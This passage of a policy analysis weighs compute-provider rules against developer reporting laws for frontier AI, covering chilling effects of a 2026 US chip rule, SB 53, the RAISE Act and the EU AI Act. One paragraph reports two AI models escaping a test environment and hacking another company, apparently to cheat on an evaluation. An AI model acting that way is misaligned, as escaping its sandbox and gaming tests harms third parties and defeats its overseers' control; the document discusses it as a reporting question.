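The timing is clearer for MN Holdings, another Malaysian company with data-centre business. Its shares fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17, the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was a low point during the day, so it is weak evidence of how much value the company lost permanently.

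Nvidia's investors seemed less worried. On the same day, the company forecast sales of $130 billion for the next quarter, and its shares rose nearly 4% in late trading (The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026)). The forecast excluded China (Wraight's *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (2026)). It also had a margin of 3%, or $3.9 billion, either way, so a considerable loss of business in Southeast Asia could fall within it.

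The clearest report of a company taking action came nine days later. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, then told buyers there that they could not have their orders. It was unclear from the report whether the halt was temporary. If Nvidia was only waiting for licences, the servers may arrive a few months late.

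Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. A sale of chips is stronger evidence of a chilling effect than a complaint about the rule, because the seller has to give something up. But the chips can still be used after they are sold, and lawful AI work could even increase if the buyer rents them to a Thai university or an Indian start-up.

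Some comments from people in the industry were gloomier. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project who thought up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager also explained that operators may sign up for far more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, because the profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. Some of the capacity that is never built might therefore never have been needed. A property consultant in the same article thought investors had become more selective but had not left.

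Comparing Malaysian investment before and after the rule could also mislead. Teoh puts approved data-centre investment at 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of 2026, and Mustaffa puts it at 123.5 billion for the first nine months, including cloud computing. That leaves at most about 27.7 billion for July to September, compared with an average of 47.9 billion a quarter in the first half. Approvals therefore seem to have fallen by more than 40% before either the scandal or the rule. The drop may mean little, because approvals tend to come in large lumps. But The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also describes an industry already facing questions about financing and returns. If approvals are low again at the end of the year, the rule won't necessarily be the reason.

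### Which of these losses did BIS want?

BIS wanted to stop some of this business. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the agency's aim to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced AI on American chips. If ByteDance loses a cluster in Malaysia, that is therefore an intended loss rather than a chilling effect.

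AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, but the total can't be divided this way without a list of the customers. The stalled Malaysian loans can't be either. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's data-centre capacity served the Chinese market, and bankers said that about half of the financing deals had stopped. If the stalled deals were for the capacity that served China, the lenders were dropping the projects BIS was worried about. But there is no evidence that they were for that capacity, and nervous lenders may stop lending without checking carefully.

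Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If so, some of the servers Nvidia held back in November might have been on their way to smugglers, and stopping those shipments was part of the aim.

Lawful and unwanted business are harder to separate when they share a building. Suppose a Malaysian operator plans a data centre with half its space for a Chinese company and half for local hospitals and start-ups. A bank agrees to finance it because of the Chinese company's contract. When the rule makes that contract doubtful, the bank withdraws and the data centre isn't built. BIS intended the Chinese company to lose its half, but the loss of the other half is a chilling effect on local customers who have nothing to do with China.

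Nvidia's halt seems more likely than the other reactions to have hurt lawful customers, because it reportedly covered whole countries. A Singaporean hospital that had ordered servers, for example, would presumably have had to wait. Part of that wait comes from the rule's licence requirement. But American companies there are exempt from the requirement, and a grace period lets qualifying shipments already on their way arrive by December 21. If Nvidia also held back shipments covered by these exceptions, it went further than BIS required.

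### Evidence from other regulations

With so little direct evidence, research on other rules is the best guide to how large a chilling effect might be. Four studies are especially relevant:

- Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that become much heavier when a firm reaches 50 employees.
- Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, studied the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
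- Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, examined how US export controls affected the American companies that supplied Chinese customers.
- Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, looked at banks that make international payments on behalf of other banks, a business in which money-laundering checks are a major cost.

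| Study | Data | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | More than 150,000 French firms, 1994–2007 | Firms just below 50 employees and firms of other sizes | Innovation about 5.4% lower across the economy |
| Jia and colleagues | Two databases of venture-capital deals | EU start-ups and those elsewhere, before and after the law took effect | 26.1% fewer deals a month; 33.8% less money per deal |
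| Crosignani and colleagues | US suppliers and their Chinese customers | Suppliers whose customers came under export controls and other suppliers | $130 billion of lost market value |
| Rice and colleagues | International payment links, 2011–2018 | Changes over time and between countries | About 20% fewer correspondent banks |

None of these numbers applies directly to AI. The studies are more useful for understanding how firms respond to a threshold, when investors start to react, and whether suppliers drop lawful customers along with unlawful ones.

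### Staying below a threshold

A French firm with 48 employees may not pursue a new idea if success would mean hiring three more people and coming under heavier rules. Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate dips just below the 50-employee threshold. When demand for their products rises, most firms innovate more, but those just below the threshold respond less. The study measured innovation by patent applications, according to a summary by ITIF (2021), a technology think tank.

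An AI developer could behave in a similar way. If a duty began at 10^26 operations, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 might stop at 9.9 × 10^25. It would lose about 6% of its planned computation, which seems minor. The loss would be larger if a start-up gave up on a whole line of research because success would eventually require a run above the threshold.

The 5.4% estimate is probably far too high for a reporting duty. French firms pay the extra costs every year once they pass 50 employees, and nearly every successful small firm has to decide at some point whether to grow past that size. Few AI developers will ever come near 10^26 operations, and filing a report on a training run costs little compared with the run. The French comparison fits better if a rule has a low threshold, or if crossing it requires a licence that the government might refuse.

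The French rules also seemed to reduce only small improvements. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economists explain that a firm willing to bear the extra costs has reason to attempt something big, because it gains little by ending up only slightly above the threshold. A leading AI developer whose next model will be far above any threshold is in much the same position, so a reporting duty seems unlikely to change its plans. The duty is more likely to deter a small company that is deciding whether to run one more experiment.

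### When investors react

The European Union enacted GDPR in April 2016, but companies didn't have to comply until May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the venture-capital research, found considerably smaller effects on investment between those dates than after May 2018. Investment fell most for newer companies, those that worked with data, and those that sold to consumers.

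If AI investors behaved the same way, the 2024 proposal and the Diffusion Rule would have deterred little, because companies never had to comply with either. But the Malaysian lenders pulled back before they had seen a rule. One reason may be the shorter notice. European companies had two years to prepare, while BIS announced its data centre rule three days before it took effect, and a lender who expects such short notice can't safely wait for the final text.

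The size of the GDPR effect is less certain than the table suggests. The 26.1% and 33.8% figures come from a press release on PR Newswire. Taken together at face value, they imply that total investment fell by about half, whereas AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports a 36% drop, a figure from the study's published version. Data Catalyst helped fund the research and also promoted it, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

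A later study gives only partial support because several of the same economists wrote it. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors reduced their activity in the EU after the law took effect. They moved towards companies closer to home and more often invested alongside a European lead investor, which partly offset the decline. Some of the money that left European start-ups therefore went to start-ups elsewhere, so the world lost less innovation than the European figures alone suggest.

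GDPR also applied directly to the start-ups in the study, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. A duty on cloud companies would affect most start-ups only through prices, delays and extra questions. Its effect on investment should therefore be smaller than GDPR's, unless providers turned start-ups away.

### Dropping lawful customers

Crosignani and colleagues' study is the closest match, because BIS wrote the rules and the suppliers had to decide whom they could still serve. After some of their Chinese customers came under export controls, American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, which is direct evidence of overcompliance. The affected suppliers also borrowed less from banks, made less profit and employed fewer people, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with buyers in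 the United States or friendly countries.

Some of those losses were unavoidable, since a company can't stop selling to a large customer without losing revenue. The $130 billion is also a loss to shareholders, which isn't the same as a loss of research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that argues against loosening AI rules to win a race with China, cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation among affected firms. A study that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The two findings are compatible, because a chip company can lose sales and still keep its engineers working.

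Banks have gone further and dropped whole classes of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office used a survey to estimate that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico limited accounts, or didn't offer them, to customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because those customers attracted closer attention from regulators. Cross-border trade and cash-heavy businesses are legal, but checking them costs money and a small account earns little.

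Rice and colleagues found a similar retreat in banking between countries. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance, which is partly what regulators wanted, but honest people there also need to send and receive money. Other causes, such as bank mergers and low profits, may explain some of the 20% decline.

A cloud company deciding whether to serve a small foreign customer would face much the same calculation as these banks, so the evidence supports the trade groups' worry about the 2024 proposal. It gives much less reason to worry that cloud companies would turn away customers who rent tens of thousands of chips.

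### Does the spending boom show that nothing was deterred?

AI spending has kept growing throughout this period. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

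Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion in total in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion, so the increase would be up to about 80%.

These figures make it hard to believe that proposed or threatened rules have crippled the industry. The rules may still have deterred some investment, but nobody knows what spending would have been without them. If, for example, the four companies would otherwise have spent 85% more than in 2025, their total would have reached about $759 billion, and the rules would have deterred about $19 billion of investment during a boom.

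Most of the total spending also comes from companies that would have had the least trouble with the rules. Suppose 10,000 students and small start-ups each gave up on a $5,000 experiment. Spending would fall by $50 million, or less than 0.01% of $740 billion. No one would notice the loss in the spending figures, even if one of those experiments would have led to an important discovery.

Nvidia's sales are a particularly poor guide to what happens in Malaysia. When buyers want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can take a server that it can't ship to Kuala Lumpur and sell it to somebody in Texas. Its revenue stays the same, but a Malaysian developer goes without the server. For the same reason, it doesn't help much to compare SemiAnalysis's $12.58 billion with Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, of which it is about 12%. The figures are also hard to compare because the first is for rental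 business, which may run for years, and the second is for hardware sold in three months.

Most of the boom also took place where no such duty was in force, so the spending is weak evidence about the rules' effect. American companies were building data centres in the United States for American customers, and neither the 2024 proposal's AI reports nor the November rule would have covered this.

### How could a study settle it?

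One approach is to compare activity before and after several rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) does this for software. It counts how often people copied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub each week around four US policy events from 2022 to 2024, and compares projects related to language models with other projects. A similar study could count new cloud accounts, chip rentals or training jobs, but it would need better location data than the GitHub study, which classifies activity as Chinese or American by the hour of the day.

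If a future law made providers report every customer with at least, say, 10,000 H100s, researchers could compare customers just below the threshold with customers just above it. The two groups should be similar except that only the second would be reported. But customers can choose how many chips to rent, so researchers should also check whether unusually many are just below the threshold.

| Customer's cluster | Customers expected without the rule | Customers observed |
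|---|---|---|
| 9,000–9,999 H100s | 100 | 130 |
| 10,000–10,999 H100s | 90 | 50 |

Forty customers are missing above the threshold and 30 extra ones have appeared below it. The simplest explanation is that 30 customers rented slightly smaller clusters to avoid the duty. The other ten may have cancelled their projects, moved abroad or divided their work between two providers, and only cancellation is clearly a loss of research. To find out what these ten did, the researchers would need records from several providers and would probably have to interview the customers.

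The November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is less suitable. It counts computing power for companies tied to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, so a drop above it would mostly show the rule working as BIS intended. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power for these customers, which suggests another problem, that a data centre could cross the threshold by reorganising its network.

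The licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries offers a better test, because it also applies to operators with no Chinese customers. Researchers could count these operators' projects and those of similar operators in countries that need no licence, then subtract one group's change from the other's. Suppose each group would have grown from 100 projects to 105 without the rule, but the rule led operators to abandon 15 projects in the listed countries and move another ten.

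| | Projects before | Projects after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed countries | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Other countries | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| **Difference** | | | **−35** |

The usual calculation gives a loss of 35 projects when only 15 disappeared, because it double-counts the 10 that moved, once as a loss in the listed countries and once as a gain elsewhere. A good study would have to trace individual projects across borders.

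Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing data centres within Malaysia, where the licence requirement covers locally owned ones but exempts American-owned ones. Both kinds use the same electricity grid and were operating during the Megaspeed scandal. If local operators without Chinese customers fell behind similar American ones after November 19, the licence requirement would be a likely cause. The researchers would still have to check whether customers had simply moved from local operators to American ones, and whether Nvidia had kept shipping to the American operators.

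Identity checks are easier to study because a provider could run an experiment, asking a random half of its new customers for the documents that the 2024 proposal required and letting the others sign up as usual. If 40% of people normally finish signing up, the provider would need about 9,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 38%. It could then compare how much computing the two groups used over six months and how many accounts it closed for abuse in each. If the checks mainly drove away hackers, abuse would fall sharply and ordinary use would hardly change.

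This wouldn't work for the largest customers, because there may be only a few dozen of them and each negotiates its own contract. Researchers would have to reconstruct individual decisions from contracts, board papers and interviews, and ask what each company had planned before it heard about the rule.

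## Would rules on developers work better?

A developer already knows most of what its compute provider can't see, including what data it used, what the model can do, who can access the weights and what has gone wrong. A government can require the developer to report these things, as California and the European Union now do and New York will from January 1, 2027. These laws require much better information than any rule on providers could collect, but governments receive it only from developers that come forward.

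### Three laws on developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, it places no duties on compute providers. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heavier duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

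Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it sends the emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, so officials can learn about unreleased models.

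Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, although she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it much closer to California's law. The two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. One difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can write further rules. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert.

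The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that a recent package of amendments postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that amount, then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

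The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

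In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A cloud company could have answered almost none of this. The 2024 federal proposal also covered past security incidents, but it directed the question to the cloud provider.

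### What a developer can leave out

SB 53 has the same threshold problem as a provider rule. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If the company counted operations the way the law does, those models are not "frontier models", and it can release them without the reports that SB 53 requires. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The EU's lower threshold covers more of these models.

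The revenue test leaves another gap. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing does not count as a "large" developer in California, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework, no matter how much computing power it uses.

California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the incident might still qualify under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a company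 had to report such an incident.

The EU's requirement to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, though nobody could yet enforce it. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Even a complete report is the developer's own account. In November, three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these, including claims about compute use and evaluation results. Compute providers could help verify the claims about compute use, but not those about evaluation results.

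### What a provider could add

Providers are most useful for finding developers that don't report to the regulator. Suppose providers' records show 12 customers with at least 10,000 H100s each, and only nine have reported as AI developers. The regulator could then ask the other three how they use their chips. Two may be running an online shop or forecasting the weather, but the third may be training a large model. With a law on developers alone, the regulator would have no reason to contact any of them. But the regulator would need the customers' consent or a change in federal privacy law to get such a list.

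Compute records can also limit how much a developer is able to hide. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips did, lets an inspector check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. For example, suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for 90 days and can prove what 80% of them were doing. The other 20,000 could perform at most:

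20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.6 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

This assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 60% of peak speed. In that time, the developer could have hidden a run nine times the EU's threshold, but not one of 10^26 operations.

This is harder when the developer owns its chips, because the provider is then not independent. Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections, which a government could begin immediately, and whistleblower programmes, which they expect to work well for many kinds of claim. Most of the more technical methods they reviewed in 2024 needed years of further research. An employee can report that a company ignored a failed safety test, which monitoring electricity use would not reveal. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Office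 has its own whistleblower tool.

### Designs that divide the work

Several proposals would give both the developer and the provider something to do.

BSA wanted foreign customers to notify the US government themselves when they used a large amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. The provider would only check that they had done so. It would not have to ask about the model or send anyone's records to Commerce, which would avoid most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

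BSA's check would show that a notice exists, but not that it is true. BSA also didn't say what would happen if there were no notice. If the provider told Commerce, it would disclose information about its customer, and the privacy problem would return. It could instead withhold the chips until it saw an official receipt, without disclosing anything. This would make the provider a minor enforcer, since it would only have to check for a document and compare the declared number of chips with the contract.

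BSA also suggested that developers everywhere report their compute to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. A French developer would then report to France, no matter who owned the data centre it used. This would work only among governments that trust each other.

Feldgoise and Dohmen advise starting with identity checks and delaying the AI reports until allies adopt similar rules. The disadvantage is that the reports might never begin, because allies have no obligation to adopt such rules.

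Since 2024, the EU has begun enforcing duties on developers, not on cloud companies, so an American rule modelled on the 2024 proposal would have no close European equivalent. The US and the EU could more easily exchange developers' reports. EU officials are renewing their push for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk, but BIS may struggle to contribute. Its office for working with allies on export controls was completely vacant by April 2026, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics.

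A third design, already in the 2024 proposal, exempted providers from most of the identity rules if they ran a good programme for deterring abuse. BSA liked the idea but found the terms too vague for companies to invest in such a programme, since the proposal gave no deadline for Commerce's decision, no clear rule for the waiting period and no way to appeal. BSA preferred an automatic exemption for providers that met recognised security standards. Such an exemption could be sensible for dealing with hacking, but it does little for AI oversight, because an ordinary training run shows none of the signs of an attack.

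A government could also require identity checks only above a compute threshold, as Heim and colleagues proposed. This would work well alongside a law on developers, because providers would identify the large users and developers would explain what they are doing.

### Can regulators use the reports?

A report is useful only if someone has time to read it and follow up, and BIS is short of staff, as the table shows.

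| | Recent figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement positions** | 299 | 669 requested for fiscal 2027 |
| **Enforcement officials overseas** | 25 | 65 requested |
| **Licence applications processed** | 30,500 in 2025 | Nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023 |
| **Average processing time** | 62 days in 2025 | 38 days in 2023 |
| **Technology supply-chain office** | About half of roughly 85 staff gone | No increase requested |

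The enforcement figures come from Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. The 2025 licensing figures come from a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which cites BIS's annual reports and press coverage. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, wrote it. In the Bloomberg story, a person familiar with the agency partly blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications, so staff losses don't explain the whole decline.

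Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies need a licence by February 17. If a licence takes 62 days, the 2025 average, the application would have to arrive by about December 17. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Japan and Canada. With a wait that long, the application would have to arrive by December 3. Applications involving Chinese tenants could well take longer than either average.

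Enforcement abroad looks harder still. The rule depends on who uses data centres in dozens of countries, and BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas to check this, so it may learn of a suspicious tenant but have nobody available to visit.

Reviving the 2024 proposal would add work for the supply-chain office, which is responsible for that part of Commerce's regulations. The office has around 43 people left and a large new rule on connected cars to administer. Under the proposal, it would also receive an annual certification from every cloud provider. BIS's estimates of the number of providers ranged from 25 to 1,837. The office could easily manage 25 certifications, but 1,837 would be about 43 for each remaining employee. BSA warned that Commerce would need many new staff to read certifications that mostly repeated the previous year's, and suggested that providers file only when something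 significant changed.

Laws on developers produce far fewer reports than rules on compute providers, but each report takes more expertise to assess. The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its powers took effect. If 20 companies came under the stricter duties, the unit would have fewer than two people for each. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to review every incident report from a frontier developer, but it gives neither that office nor the attorney general the power to block a model's release.

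### Laws that pull the other way

Some laws would make both kinds of duty harder to impose. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. If the state restricts that ability in a way that infringes on property rights or free expression, it must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

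The act would probably matter most for a rule that cuts customers off, like SB 1047's requirement that providers be able to shut down a customer's resources. A duty to keep billing records is easier to defend, because the customer can still use the chips. The act doesn't stop a private cloud company from refusing a customer, and as a state law it can't override federal export controls.

Congress could have a larger effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would also override state laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on the final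 wording, either draft could suspend California's and New York's laws. The House draft could therefore reduce what American officials learn from developers, while the Senate draft could let them block unsafe models, which neither state can do.

### Three invented developers

The differences are easier to see with examples. All three developers here are imaginary:

- An American laboratory trains its largest model with 3 × 10^26 operations in its own data centres. It sells the model in California and Europe.
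- A French start-up rents 1,000 H100s from an American provider for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, they perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations.
- A developer with a Chinese parent company rents 40,000 H100s in Japan from an American provider. It uses a foreign reseller, hides its parent and reports to nobody. Its training run exceeds 10^26 operations.

The table shows what a regulator would learn about each one under the rule. The threshold in the last row is 10,000 H100s, and that design also counts a company's use of its own chips.

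| Design | American laboratory | French start-up | Hidden developer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer laws** | Safety framework, evaluation summaries, incidents | Basic model documents, if it offers the model in the EU | Nothing, unless somebody informs on it | Developers |
| **2024 federal proposal** | Nothing | Identity, if investigators ask the provider; a training report if the model is covered | The reseller's name; the developer's only if the reseller's check works | Providers, resellers and their customers |
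| **November 2026 licences** | Nothing about its models | Nothing | Its parent and number of chips, if the data centre discovers the parent and applies | Chip sellers, data centres and their customers |
| **Customer reports, provider confirms** | Nothing, because it is American | Nothing | A notice, which may be false, if the provider insists on one | Mainly large foreign customers |
| **Identity checks now, AI reports once allies match** | Nothing | Identity, if investigators ask | At first, only what the reseller recorded | Providers first, then developers too |
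| **Abuse-deterrence exemption** | Nothing | Nothing, unless its activity looks malicious | The same | Providers |
| **Identity checks above a threshold** | Chips and hours, from its own records | Nothing | The reseller, and perhaps the developer after a thorough investigation | Large providers and customers |

Only the developer laws reveal much about the laboratory, which is also the developer most likely to build the most capable model. It can easily afford the reports, since California's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

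The start-up's bill is about $4.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. A $100,000 investigation would add 2.3% to that, and a regulator would gain little from it unless the model was dangerous for its size. The November rule can still inconvenience the start-up. Its 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit for companies tied to China, so a data centre outside the United States would have to make sure that the start-up's parent company was really French.

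A hidden developer is the hardest case for every design. Under a developer law, regulators can punish it for failing to report, but only after somebody finds it. The provider at least knows that a reseller has ordered 40,000 chips, and could refuse to supply them until it sees a receipt proving that the final user has reported to a regulator. The developer would then have to give up the chips, identify itself or get the reseller to submit a false report. A false report would give investigators a document to check and a named company to question. But the reseller could split the order among four providers so that each sees only 10,000 chips, and the regulator would then need to compare receipts from all four.
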